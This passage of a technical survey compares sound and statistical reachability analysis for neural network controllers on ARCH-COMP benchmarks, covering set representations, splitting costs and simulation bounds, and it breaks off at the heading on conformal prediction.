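# Statistical and Sound Reachability Compared on Neural Network Control Benchmarks

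## Neural control loops and the two kinds of guarantee

A neural network control system is a physical system, called the plant, whose control inputs come from a neural network. The network repeatedly reads the plant's state and outputs a command, such as a torque, a thrust or a steering angle, which changes that state. Engineers usually train these controllers by reinforcement learning or by imitating an existing controller, and neither method proves that the resulting controller is safe. One way to look for a proof is reachability analysis, which computes every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states and checks whether any of them is forbidden. Sound methods enclose those states by mathematical argument, while statistical methods infer an enclosure from simulated runs and attach a probability to it. Developers of both kinds of tool report systems as "verified", although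 only sound methods guarantee that the enclosure contains every reachable state.

The usual test bed is ARCH-COMP AINNCS, a yearly friendly competition for tools that check closed loops with neural network controllers. It began in 2019 with five benchmarks and three tools, which verified fewer than two benchmarks each on average (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*). *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition, in which the developers of four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. The organisers run all the tools on the same hardware and publish the verdicts without ranking the tools. The controllers are small by present standards, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the plants have between two and twelve state variables.

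### The closed loop

A differential equation describes the plant:

dx/dt = f(x, u),

where x is the state and u the control input. The controller does not act continuously. It reads the state once every control period Δ, computes an input, and holds that input until the next reading. If N stands for the network together with any scaling of its output, then

u(t) = N(x(kΔ)) for kΔ ≤ t < (k+1)Δ.

Engineers call this arrangement sample-and-hold. A verification problem consists of the loop, a set of allowed initial states, a time horizon and a specification. A safety specification requires the system to stay within or avoid certain states, and a goal specification requires it to reach a certain region within the time horizon.

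The single pendulum is the smallest of the competition benchmarks. A ball of mass 0.5 sits at the end of a massless beam of length 0.5, without friction and with gravity set to 1. The state has two components, the angle θ from the upright position and the angular velocity ω. With these constants the equations of motion become

dθ/dt = ω,  dω/dt = 2 sin θ + 8T,

where T is the torque that the network chooses. The network reads the angle and the velocity every 0.05 s. The initial set is the rectangle [1.0, 1.175] × [0, 0.2], so the pendulum starts between about 57 and 67 degrees from upright, either at rest or still falling outwards. The specification requires θ to lie in [0, 1] at every moment from 0.5 s to 1 s.

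Every allowed start is therefore at or beyond the edge of the permitted range, and the controller has ten periods to bring the pendulum back. The hardest start is plausibly the upper corner of the rectangle, with θ = 1.175 and ω = 0.2. To reach θ = 1 from there in half a second at constant acceleration, the pendulum needs about −2.2 rad/s², while gravity at that angle accelerates it outwards at about 1.8 rad/s².

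### Reachable sets, tubes and verdicts

Write x(t; x₀) for the state at time t of the trajectory that starts at x₀. The reachable set at time t is the collection of all such states,

R(t) = { x(t; x₀) : x₀ in the initial set },

and if the plant is subject to disturbances, the collection runs over those as well. The reachable tube is the reachable sets over the whole horizon taken together. For the pendulum, R(0) is the initial rectangle. Half a second later the rectangle has become some bent patch in the plane of angle and velocity, and no general formula gives its outline. Sound tools therefore compute an enclosure Ω(t), a set of manageable shape that contains R(t), by pushing whole sets through the network and the differential equation one step after another.

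An enclosure is enough for a proof. Suppose every angle in Ω(t) lies in [0, 1] for all t between 0.5 and 1 s. Every real trajectory lies inside Ω(t), so all of them meet the specification, including the infinitely many that nobody simulated. The tool then returns "verified". The argument for a goal specification is much the same. If the enclosure at some permitted time lies wholly inside the goal region, every trajectory has reached the goal.

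An enclosure that goes outside the permitted range does not prove that the system violates the specification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true angles at 0.5 s fill the interval [0.80, 0.99]. An enclosure with angles [0.79, 0.995] proves the specification at that moment. An enclosure with angles [0.76, 1.02] is also correct because it contains every reachable state, but it extends 0.02 rad beyond the permitted range. The enclosure alone does not show whether real trajectories reach that excess or the method added it, so the tool has to return "unknown".

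One remedy is splitting, which means cutting the initial set into pieces and enclosing the trajectories from each piece separately. In the 2024 competition, the developers of JuliaReach, a reachability suite written in Julia, cut the pendulum's small rectangle into 3 × 4 boxes. The developers of NNV, a Matlab tool from Vanderbilt University, cut it into 35 × 40.

Sometimes no practical amount of precision is enough. In the spacecraft docking benchmark, the craft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. CORA, a Matlab toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, returns "unknown". In Sasaki and colleagues, its developers report that the simulated runs look stable while the computed set "explodes over time". The benchmark also leaves little room for overestimation, because at the fastest and closest allowed start the speed is 0.396 and the limit is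 0.403. JuliaReach also fails on the full initial set, but succeeds once its developers halve the range of starting velocities.

The remaining verdict, "falsified", needs only one trajectory that violates the specification. A sound tool may still need to do more than simulate that trajectory, because ordinary simulation has numerical error. CORA first simulates random runs, and if one violates the specification, it encloses that run using reachability analysis to confirm the violation. JuliaReach similarly encloses a trajectory from a chosen starting point in a validated set.

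### Three claims under one word

In the strongest sense, "verified" means that every trajectory of the model stays inside the computed tube and that the tube satisfies the specification. This sound guarantee involves no probability, so it does not depend on how likely each initial state is.

The claim depends on the model. In 2026, CORA, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach, a tool from the University of Illinois, all verified the pendulum. immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, falsified it, and its team showed a run from the upper corner of the rectangle that is still outside the permitted range at 0.5 s. The verdicts do not contradict each other, because the immrax team analysed a slightly different pendulum. immrax supports only continuous feedback, in which the network updates the torque at every instant instead of holding it for 0.05 s. The disagreement suggests that the margin at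 that corner is thin. It also means that a sound verdict on one version of a loop does not carry over to another, even a similar one.

A weaker claim keeps the words "every trajectory" and adds a probability that the method got it right:

P( R(t) ⊆ Ω(t) for all t considered ) ≥ 1 − γ.

In a statistical guarantee, the probability is over the random draws that the method makes. GoTube, from the Vienna company DatenVorsprung, became the first statistical tool to enter the competition in 2024, with γ = 0.1, or 90% confidence. This means that if the method were run many times with fresh random draws, at least nine tubes in ten would contain every trajectory. Any particular tube either contains every trajectory or does not, and if it does not, the guarantee does not limit the share outside it to one in ten or any other value.

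Confidence also falls when many verdicts must all be right. If ten independent verdicts each hold with probability exactly 0.9, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. GoTube computes its pendulum tube only at given time steps, whereas the specification covers every moment between 0.5 and 1 s. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call GoTube's results impressive and add that the comparison with the sound tools "may not be fair".

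The weakest of the three claims gives up "every trajectory". It starts from a probability distribution W over the initial states and promises only that most trajectories drawn from it stay inside:

P( coverage of the tube ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − β,

where the coverage of a tube is the probability that a new trajectory, with its start drawn from W, stays inside it. There are two probabilities because there are two sources of luck. The allowance ε is for new trajectories that escape a good tube, and β is for the chance that the sample was unrepresentative and the tube is a bad one. With ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, at least 99 runs of the method in 100 produce a tube that holds at least 95% of trajectories.

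Some methods combine the two probabilities into one. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) guarantee that the states of a new run lie in the computed set with probability at least 1 − ε, where the probability is over both the sampled data and the new run. Their method needs only a simulator that produces trajectories. This is a large part of the statistical approach's appeal, because many real systems contain look-up tables or proprietary code for which nobody has usable equations.

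### A pendulum with an unsafe corner

For the version of the pendulum benchmark used until 2023, the coverage claim is true and the sound claim is false. Its initial set was slightly larger, [1.0, 1.2] × [0, 0.2], and the system violated its specification. Manzanas Lopez (2023) reports that all three tools in that year's competition falsified the specification. JuliaReach did so from the upper corner, θ = 1.2 and ω = 0.2, where the violation appears within eleven control periods. For 2024 the organisers cut the largest starting angle from 1.2 to 1.175, and all four sound tools then verified the pendulum.

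We assume that the network stayed the same, as the organisers' account of the change implies. Every unsafe start then lies in the strip they removed, where θ is between 1.175 and 1.2, which makes up 12.5% of the old rectangle. If a tube that a sound tool computed for the smaller rectangle is reused for the larger one, and starts are uniformly distributed over the larger one, at least 87.5% of trajectories stay in the tube and meet the specification. This establishes the coverage claim with ε = 0.125 without any sampling, but the sound claim is false because the trajectory from the upper corner leaves the tube and violates the specification.

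The verdicts do not show how much of the strip is unsafe, so they do not establish whether a higher coverage, such as 99%, also holds. The unsafe part was probably not tiny, because CORA found a violation of the same benchmark with random simulations (Manzanas Lopez, 2022).

The 87.5% also depends on the uniform distribution. If we instead use a Gaussian centred on the middle of the rectangle, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the angle and truncated at the edges, the strip carries only 4.6% of the probability. The guaranteed coverage then rises to 95.4% with the same controller and tube. But if something in the pendulum's surroundings tends to release it near the upper corner, the true coverage could be far lower than either figure. Hashemi and colleagues built their method to address this problem by extending the guarantee to all distributions within a chosen distance of the one they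 sampled.

When a benchmark specifies only a set of initial states, as the pendulum does, the user of a coverage method has to choose the distribution of those states. Hashemi and colleagues use a uniform or truncated Gaussian distribution. A coverage figure may apply to each time step separately or to the whole trajectory at once, and covering the whole trajectory is much stricter. If 95% coverage for all twenty steps and both coordinates of the pendulum were obtained by adding up the separate error allowances, the bound on each coordinate at each step would have to hold with probability 99.875%.

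This makes it hard to rank the two approaches overall, but three quantities can be compared. Running time is how long a tool takes to reach a verdict or compute a tube. Dimension is the number of state variables in the plant, which is two for the pendulum and twelve for the largest competition benchmarks. Tightness is how little the computed set exceeds the true reachable set, measured by volume, width or distance. Comparing tightness requires some care with coverage methods, because their sets may omit part of the reachable set and can therefore be smaller than any sound enclosure.

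## How sound tools compute reachable sets and why their cost grows

Sound tools build their enclosure one control period at a time. Because the loop holds the control input constant between readings, each period splits into bounding the output of a neural network over a set of inputs and bounding the solutions of a differential equation over a set of starting states. Researchers had already studied these two problems separately. The main difficulty is combining them in every period without inflating the set each time.

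### One control period

*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that CORA follows. Let Ω be the enclosure of the states at the start of a period.

1. Compute a set U that contains the network's output for every state in Ω.
2. Combine Ω and U into one set of state-control pairs.
3. Starting from that set, enclose the solutions of the extended system dx/dt = f(x, u), du/dt = 0 for one period. The second equation expresses that the input stays constant.
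4. Drop the control coordinates and use the resulting set of states as the next Ω.

The plant step produces one enclosure for the end of the period and another for all the moments during it, and the tool checks the second against the specification. For the pendulum, the combined set has three dimensions (angle, velocity and torque), and the tool runs the four steps twenty times.

Most of the trouble arises in step 2, as an invented plant with one state variable, dx/dt = u, shows. Its controller outputs u = −x every half second. Over one period the state moves from x to x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so the set [−1, 1] shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5]. If the tool passes on only the two ranges, x in [−1, 1] and u in [−1, 1], the plant step must allow for x = 1 together with u = 1, a pair that this controller never produces, and the result is [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten periods the true set has a half-width of about 0.001,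 and the computed set about 58. The computed set still encloses the true one, but it is too large to be useful.

The remedy is to record how the quantities depend on each other. If x = α, where α can be anything in [−1, 1], and u = −α with the same α, then x + 0.5u is exactly 0.5α. If the tool can only bound the network's output to within 0.1, a second symbol β in [−1, 1] represents the error. The control becomes u = −α + 0.1β, and the new state 0.5α + 0.05β lies in [−0.55, 0.55]. The tools differ mainly in how much of this dependence they keep from one step to the next.

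### The wrapping effect

A set can grow needlessly even without a controller. Take the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] and a plant that rotates every state by 45 degrees per step. The corners of the square are at distance √2 from the centre, and after one step they lie on the axes. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is therefore [−√2, √2] × [−√2, √2], which is √2 times as wide as the original. If the tool rotates this box and encloses it in an upright box again, the width grows by another factor of √2:

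width after n steps = 2 · (√2)ⁿ.

After eight steps the true square has made a full turn and is back where it started. The computed box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area, an overestimate known as the wrapping effect.

Smaller steps make the widening worse. A rotation by an angle φ of up to 90 degrees widens the box by a factor of cos φ + sin φ. A quarter turn in a single step doesn't widen the box, because the result is an upright square again. The same turn doubles the width in two steps and multiplies it by about 3.8 in nine. As the steps become very small, the factor approaches e^(π/2), or about 4.8.

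A zonotope avoids this problem for linear motion. It consists of all points

c + ζ₁g₁ + … + ζₚgₚ, with every ζ in [−1, 1],

where c is the centre and the vectors g are called generators. To rotate a zonotope, a tool rotates its centre and generators, and the result is exact. Nonlinear plants and networks add error terms, however, and each error term needs a new generator. Tools must merge generators from time to time to keep the computation manageable, and merging them usually means enclosing part of the set in a box again. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) makes this trade-off explicit, with a limit on the number of independent symbols that fixes the cost of the computation.

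### Set representations in five tools

**NNV** uses star sets for the network. A star set has a centre and generators like a zonotope, but its coefficients can be restricted by any linear constraints instead of each ranging over [−1, 1]. This suits ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) for an input z. If z has the same sign over the whole set, the neuron is linear there and causes no error. If z ranges from −1 to 1, NNV can either split the set at the kink in the graph at z = 0 or enclose the graph in a triangle. Splitting gives the exact output, but in the worst case a network with v neurons produces 2^v pieces. The triangle is a tighter enclosure than the parallelogram used with a plain zonotope, with an area of 0.5 instead of 1.

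NNV then passes the result to CORA's algorithms for the plant. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) criticises this handover because converting between set types discards dependencies. Star sets preserve linear relations inside the network, but the conversion loses much of the link between a state and its control input. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) attributes the benchmarks that NNV left undecided to its conservative approach.

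**CORA** uses polynomial zonotopes, in which products and powers of the symbols may multiply the generators, so the sets can be curved and non-convex. It replaces each neuron with a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error. For a ReLU neuron whose input z ranges from −1 to 1, Kochdumper and colleagues' formula gives the polynomial 0.25(z + 1)², with an error in [−0.25, 0]. The best parallelogram has an error of ±0.25, which is twice as wide.

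The control set is then a polynomial in the same symbols as the state set, and CORA keeps those symbols when it combines the two. This preserves even nonlinear dependence between state and control, but the number of terms grows quickly with each layer. By Kochdumper and colleagues' formulas, a quadratic step turns h generators into h + h(h + 1)/2. Four generators become 14 after one layer, 119 after two and 7,259 after three, not counting error terms. Merging terms with identical powers reduces these counts to 14, 69 and 494. For deep networks, they recommend cutting the number of generators after each layer or using linear approximations in some layers. Either choice discards some of the nonlinear dependence.

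**JuliaReach** uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, which covers everything that the polynomial misses. To pass the state set to the network, JuliaReach keeps the linear part and encloses the rest in a box. In an example from Schilling and colleagues, one coordinate of the set is

0.6x₁² − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 1.7, with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1].

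The squared term lies between 0 and 0.6, so the conversion replaces it with 0.3 ± 0.3. The coordinate becomes 2.0 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ ± 0.3, which loses the ± 0.3 term's dependence on x₁.

This loss affects only the copy that goes into the network. After the network step, JuliaReach returns to the original Taylor model of the state and updates only the control inputs, so it preserves the dependence among the state variables from one period to the next. However, the published algorithm gives the polynomial for each control input its own variable, which suggests that the plant step treats the inputs as independent of the state.

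**CROWN-Reach** also uses Taylor models for the plant, but bounds the network with linear functions of its input:

Ax + b₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ Ax + b₂ for every x in the set.

The underlying method, CROWN, works backwards from the output. For a neuron with inputs from −1 to 1, it bounds the activation function with one line above and one below. If the neuron has a negative weight in the output, an upper bound on the output requires only the lower line. A forward calculation must fix its approximation at each layer before using the later weights. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), which describes a closely related method, identifies this as the reason forward propagation accumulates error.

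The two bounds above share the slope A, so they represent the controller as a linear function plus an interval, which is a simple Taylor model. Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach combines its linear bounds symbolically with the plant's Taylor models. The plant step therefore keeps the linear dependence of control on state, while an interval covers any curvature in the network's response. It is not clear whether CROWN-Reach also uses a shared slope, because its developers are still preparing the paper that describes the algorithm in detail.

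Using CROWN does not by itself prevent wrapping. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to bound a whole discrete-time step, controller and plant together, and repeat this from the resulting set. This preserves the dependence between state and control within a step. If the result of each step is a box, however, the next step starts without the relations between state variables.

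**immrax** tracks a box through time, moving each face at an upper bound on how fast trajectories on that face can move outwards. A plant with n state variables becomes an "embedding system" with 2n variables, the lower and upper limits of the box, and a single trajectory of this system describes the entire tube. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) develops this method with CROWN bounds for the controller.

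In the one-variable example, each face is a single point. If the controller acts continuously, as immrax assumes, the upper face at x = r moves with velocity −r and the enclosure is exact. For a rotating square, the outward speed of each face equals the half-width, so the box grows as e^t, which is again a factor of 4.8 over a quarter turn at unit speed. The interval method preserves part of the link between state and control but discards the relations between state variables. A newer algorithm in immrax linearises the system around a central trajectory and uses polytopes, which can have slanted faces, so it can retain linear relations that a box cannot represent.

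### Splitting and its price

When an enclosure is too loose, the usual response is to split the initial set. In the one-variable example without shared symbols, splitting it into ten pieces reduces the result after one period from [−1.5, 1.5] to [−0.6, 0.6], close to the exact answer. Each piece still grows by half every period, so the tool would need 116 pieces to keep the result within ±0.5 after ten periods.

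In more dimensions these numbers multiply. Cutting each of d uncertain dimensions into k parts requires

k × k × … × k = k^d

separate analyses. With 116 parts in each of four dimensions, that comes to about 181 million. Developers therefore choose the number of parts for each dimension individually and leave some dimensions whole. The splits below come from Sasaki and colleagues, except those for NNV, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported in 2025. TORA is a cart on a spring with a rotating weight as its actuator, and it has four state variables.

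| Benchmark | Tool | Split | Analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | JuliaReach | 3 × 4 | 12 |
| Single pendulum | NNV | 35 × 40 | 1,400 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | CROWN-Reach | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | JuliaReach | 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 | 240 |
| TORA, tanh controller | JuliaReach | none | 1 |
| TORA, tanh controller | NNV | 4 × 8 × 6 × 4 | 768 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | JuliaReach | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 | 72 |
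| Double pendulum, less robust controller | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 | 225 |
| Quadrotor | CROWN-Reach | 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 | 1,024 |

NNV uses far more pieces than JuliaReach on the same problems, which is consistent with its loss of dependence at the interface. But the counts are only a rough measure of precision, because developers set them by hand and may use more pieces than necessary. JuliaReach uses twenty times as many pieces as CROWN-Reach on TORA but about a third as many on the double pendulum.

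The quadrotor has twelve state variables, but only six are uncertain at the start. Splitting each of those six into eight parts would require 262,144 analyses. If all twelve were uncertain, the same split would require about 69 billion. The pieces are independent, so a tool can analyse them in parallel, as CROWN-Reach does. Parallel hardware divides the running time by the number of pieces it can process at once, but the number of analyses still grows exponentially with the number of variables split.

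### What drives the cost

For a tool that splits only the initial set, the total work is roughly

k^d × K × (cost of one network step + cost of one plant step),

where K is the number of control periods. The number of uncertain dimensions d is in the exponent, so it matters most. The number of state variables has a milder effect on the plant step. A polynomial of order q in p variables has (p + q)!/(p! q!) coefficients. For the quadrotor, with twelve states and three control inputs, that is 16 coefficients at order 1 and 816 at order 3. The JuliaReach developers list order 1 for the dependence on the initial state throughout their 2026 settings, and use higher orders only in time.

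A larger initial set increases k, and therefore computing time, because covering it takes more pieces of the same size. JuliaReach cannot verify the quadrotor from the full initial set, where each uncertain variable spans 0.8, but it succeeds in about ten seconds when each spans 0.008. Covering the full set with pieces of this size would take 100⁶, or a trillion, analyses, which would take about 300,000 years to run one after another. Somewhat larger pieces might also work, but splitting quickly becomes impractical in six dimensions.

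Nonlinearity makes the size of the set matter even more, because when a tool replaces a curve with a straight line, the error grows with the square of the set's width. The error widens the set, which makes the next error larger. Suppose the half-width w becomes w + 0.1w² in each period. After 14 periods, a half-width of 1 grows to about 400, while a half-width of 0.5 grows to only 1.4. This feedback may explain why halving an initial set sometimes turns an "unknown" into a proof.

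The work grows linearly with the number of control periods, but the excess in the set can grow exponentially. An excess of 1% per period compounds to a factor of 1.2 over the pendulum's 20 periods, 1.6 over the quadrotor's 50, and 145 over CartPole's 500. In the CartPole benchmark, a cart balances a pole, and the controller acts every 0.02 s for 10 s. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high control frequency is one reason most tools fail on the benchmark. CORA succeeds only after its developers shrink the initial set to 40% of its width in each dimension.

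The cost of exact methods depends heavily on network size. In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, and its controller has 128 ReLU neurons in its hidden layers. Cutting the set at every kink could produce up to 2¹²⁸ pieces, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The cost of approximate bounds grows much more slowly, and CROWN-style methods can handle far larger networks than those in the competition. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the remaining difficulties in the competition's benchmarks may come from the repeated interaction between network and plant.

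### Controllers trained for robustness

The navigation benchmark has two controllers of the same size. The standard one was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on individual states. Training for the robust one represented the uncertainty around each state as a set and used the entire set to update the weights. In 2026, CORA verified the robust controller in 2.3 s but needed 412 s and recursive splitting for the standard one. CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for the robust controller and 640 for the standard one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust controller.

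The robust controller is probably easier to verify because its output changes less when the state changes. If the output changes by at most L per unit change in the state, a state set of half-width r leads to a control set of half-width at most Lr. In the one-variable example with the link between state and control dropped, the enclosure grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5L per period, so over ten periods it grows by a factor of 58 when L = 1 and 2.6 when L = 0.2. A flatter network also tends to have narrower input ranges at its neurons, so fewer ReLU neurons have ranges that include the kink, and the network step adds less error. This explanation is an inference from how the enclosures work, since the competition results show only that the robust controller is easier to verify.

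A flatter controller can perform worse. With L = 0.2, the example controller reduces a deviation by 10% per period instead of 50%. A robust controller can also violate its specification. On the double pendulum, the controller that the organisers call "more robust" does so, although its specification has tighter limits than the less robust controller's.

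## How statistical methods bound reachable sets and how many simulations they need

Statistical methods simulate individual trajectories instead of propagating whole sets through the control loop. A single state needs no enclosing shape, so simulation has no wrapping effect and keeps the link between state and control. Apart from numerical error, every simulated end state is reachable. But a finite sample leaves gaps, so the method also needs an argument about the unsimulated trajectories.

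To guarantee that a reachable set contains every trajectory, a method must bound how far neighbouring trajectories can drift apart. A method that guarantees only that the set covers a given fraction of trajectories does not need this bound and usually needs far fewer simulations.

### The padded convex hull

Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, study a construction with four steps:

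1. Draw M initial states at random.
2. Simulate each of them up to the time of interest.
3. Take the convex hull of the end states, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all.
4. Enlarge the hull by a margin ε in every direction.

Without the padding in step 4, the hull is usually too small, because it is built from reachable states and cannot extend beyond the hull of the true reachable set. Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, prove that the unpadded hull converges to the hull of the true set as the number of samples grows. But if the reachable set is a disc, the hull of a finite number of samples never covers all of it.

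The argument for the margin uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the loop can magnify the distance between two starts. If f maps an initial state to its end state, then

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all initial states x and y.

Suppose every point on the boundary of the initial set is within ε/L of a sampled starting state. Then the end state of each boundary point is within ε of a simulated end state. If every point on the boundary of the reachable set is the end state of a point on the boundary of the initial set, the padded hull contains every reachable state.

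To find the probability of this, cover the boundary with D balls of radius ε/(2L). Let Λ be the smallest probability, over all boundary points, that a single draw lands within ε/(2L) of the point. The chance that all M draws miss the neighbourhood of one ball's centre is at most (1 − Λ)^M. Adding up these chances over all the balls gives Lew and colleagues' bound:

P( padded hull contains R(t) ) ≥ 1 − D(1 − Λ)^M.

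Because the bound concerns every trajectory, the sampling distribution affects only how quickly the draws fill the boundary.

The bound is applied to a linear plant with two state variables and a controller with two layers of five neurons. The initial set is a square with sides of 0.5, and the margin is 0.02. With L = 1 and uniform sampling along the boundary, D is 101 and Λ is 0.01. For these values, 1,376 simulations give 99.99% confidence.

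Lew and colleagues set L to 1 because the controller stabilises the loop. Stability alone does not justify this value, because trajectories in a stable loop can move apart before they converge. The same formula requires 2,896 simulations when L = 2, and it cannot give a number without a bound on L.

For a ReLU network, they show that one can estimate L by sampling gradients if at least one sample falls in each region where the network is linear. If there are 1,000 such regions and the smallest takes up a millionth of the input set, their bound requires about 16 million samples for 99.99% confidence. The argument assumes a piecewise linear map, so it does not extend directly to a loop with a nonlinear plant.

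The assumption about the boundary can also fail. Take the plant dx/dt = u with a control period of half a second, and a controller with a single ReLU neuron, u = 2 − 4 max(0, x). After one period, the state x has moved to

x + 0.5u = 1 − |x|, for x in [−1, 1].

Both ends of the interval move to 0, while the midpoint moves to 1. Sampling only the boundary would find just one point of the reachable set. Lew and colleagues address this by sampling the whole initial set and covering all of it with balls, which usually takes more simulations.

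The cost of covering grows exponentially with the number of uncertain dimensions. Suppose the initial set is a cube with sides of length 1, L is 1, and the margin is a generous 0.2. For a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶ with uniform sampling over the whole cube, the bound gives

- about 2,280 simulations in two dimensions,
- about 360 million in six,
- about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ in twelve.

At a million simulations per second, the last of these would take about 4,700 years. These counts are sufficient rather than necessary, and in the paper's two-dimensional tests the error was smaller than the bound. But for any method that uses only L, the number of simulations needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the dimension. A map with Lipschitz constant L may be flat except for one bump slightly higher than ε, with a radius of about ε/L. To rule out such a bump, the method has to sample every place where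 one could be, and the number of such places multiplies with each added dimension.

### GoTube and local stretching

*GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) is also designed to contain every trajectory, but it replaces the single constant L with estimates of how strongly the loop stretches distances around each sample. It starts from a ball of initial states and encloses the reachable states in another ball at each time step. It treats each step as the optimisation problem of finding the initial state whose trajectory is farthest from the centre of the tube at that time. *On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (2020) had already used this approach.

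The idea is as follows:

1. Draw starts uniformly from the surface of the initial ball.
2. Simulate each start and compute its stretching factor, the rate at which small distances around it grow by the time of interest.
3. Multiply the largest distance from the centre by a factor μ greater than 1, and use the result as the radius of the tube.
4. Around each sampled start, work out how large a patch of neighbouring starts must also end inside this radius.
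5. Draw more starts until the patches cover the whole surface with confidence 1 − γ.

As an invented example, suppose the initial ball has radius 1, the farthest sample ends at distance 1 from the centre, and μ is 1.5, so the tube has radius 1.5. A sample that ends at distance 0.9 from the centre is 0.6 from the tube's boundary. If the loop stretches distances around that sample's starting point by at most a factor of 3, every trajectory that starts within 0.2 of that point also ends inside the tube.

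The argument's weak point is that it needs a limit on stretching that holds across the whole patch, whereas a stretching factor measured at one start describes only its immediate neighbourhood. Simulations can estimate such a limit, but they cannot prove it without further knowledge of the system. GoTube's 1 − γ is therefore only as reliable as its estimates of stretching between the samples. If the samples miss a narrow region of strong stretching, trajectories could leave the tube even if the patches appear to cover the surface. Lew and colleagues similarly note that the guarantees of sampling methods in general rely on knowledge of the Lipschitz constant.

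They also observe that GoTube's analysis covers only ball-shaped initial sets, uniform sampling, and smooth, invertible maps from start to end state. The solution of a smooth differential equation under continuous feedback gives such a map. If the loop holds its input between readings, the map may not be invertible. For example, the one-neuron controller sends −1 and 1 to the same state. ReLU networks also have kinks, so they are not smooth.

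Local stretching factors reduce the number of simulations needed where the loop contracts, because a smaller factor allows a larger patch. If the loop contracts strongly enough, a few patches can cover the surface even in many dimensions. Otherwise, the number of patches still grows exponentially with dimension. Covering the surface of a ball of radius 1 with patches of radius 0.2 takes at least 16 patches in two dimensions and over 400 million in twelve.

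A larger μ also enlarges the patches but widens the tube. An example command in the GoTube code repository uses μ = 1.5, γ = 0.05 and batches of 10,000 samples for a CartPole model. μ limits the tube's size only relative to the smallest ball around the same centre that contains the true reachable set. If the set is long and thin, even that ball is much larger than the set.

### Scenario optimisation and the holdout test

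Scenario optimisation needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a stretching factor. The user chooses a family of shapes, such as boxes or ellipsoids, and a distribution of initial states. A computer then simulates M trajectories and finds the smallest shape in the family that contains all the sampled states:

minimise the volume of the set, subject to every sampled state lying inside it.

The guarantee concerns coverage. For a convex problem with m adjustable parameters, *Reachability of Linear Uncertain Systems* (2021) gives a bound that one can rearrange as

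M ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + m).

With this many independent samples, the shape has coverage of at least 1 − ε with confidence 1 − β.

A shape with more parameters generally depends on more of the samples, so a new sample is more likely to fall outside it. For example, a box in twelve dimensions has 24 faces, each fixed by the outermost sample in its direction, so at most 24 of the M samples determine the whole box. A new sample falls outside the box only if it is one of the outermost among all M + 1. Every sample is equally likely to be in this position, so the probability that the new one falls outside is at most 24/(M + 1).

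A box in d dimensions has 2d parameters. An ellipsoid has d for its centre and d(d + 1)/2 for its axes and their directions. In twelve dimensions that makes 24 and 90. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound gives

- box: 200 × (13.8 + 24), or 7,564 trajectories,
- ellipsoid: 200 × (13.8 + 90), or 20,764 trajectories.

This agrees with the growth rates reported in *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization* (Devonport and Arcak, 2020). The number of trajectories needed grows quadratically with the dimension for a general norm ball, such as an ellipsoid, and linearly for an axis-aligned one.

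Both counts apply to the reachable set at a single time. If the user fits a separate box for each of the quadrotor's 50 control periods and wants the guarantee to hold for the whole trajectory, there are 1,200 parameters and the bound rises to 242,764 trajectories. Sharper versions of the bound require fewer trajectories, but the number still grows with m.

A few extreme trajectories can make the fitted set much larger than the rest of the sample requires. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes a variant that discards some of these trajectories. This shrinks the set, but each discarded trajectory weakens the guarantee or increases the number of simulations needed.

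For shapes that lead to non-convex problems, the number of parameters no longer determines how many samples are needed. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) describes how to calculate the guarantee after solving the problem, using the number of samples that determine the solution. Counting them requires removing each sample in turn and solving the problem again, which is slow when there are many samples.

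The holdout test avoids this. After fitting the set by any means at all, the user simulates M fresh trajectories and checks whether they stay inside. Suppose the true coverage is below 1 − ε. Each fresh trajectory then stays inside with probability less than 1 − ε, and all M do so with probability less than (1 − ε)^M. If none of them leaves the set, the user can therefore claim coverage of at least 1 − ε with confidence

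1 − (1 − ε)^M.

For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, this requires

M = ln(10⁻⁶) / ln(0.99) = 1,374.6, rounded up to 1,375.

This formula does not include the dimension or the shape, because the test only checks whether each trajectory is inside or outside the set. The 1,375 trajectories are in addition to those used to fit the set. If the test allows up to five of the new trajectories to leave the set, it needs about 2,530 of them.

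### Conformal prediction around a trajectory model

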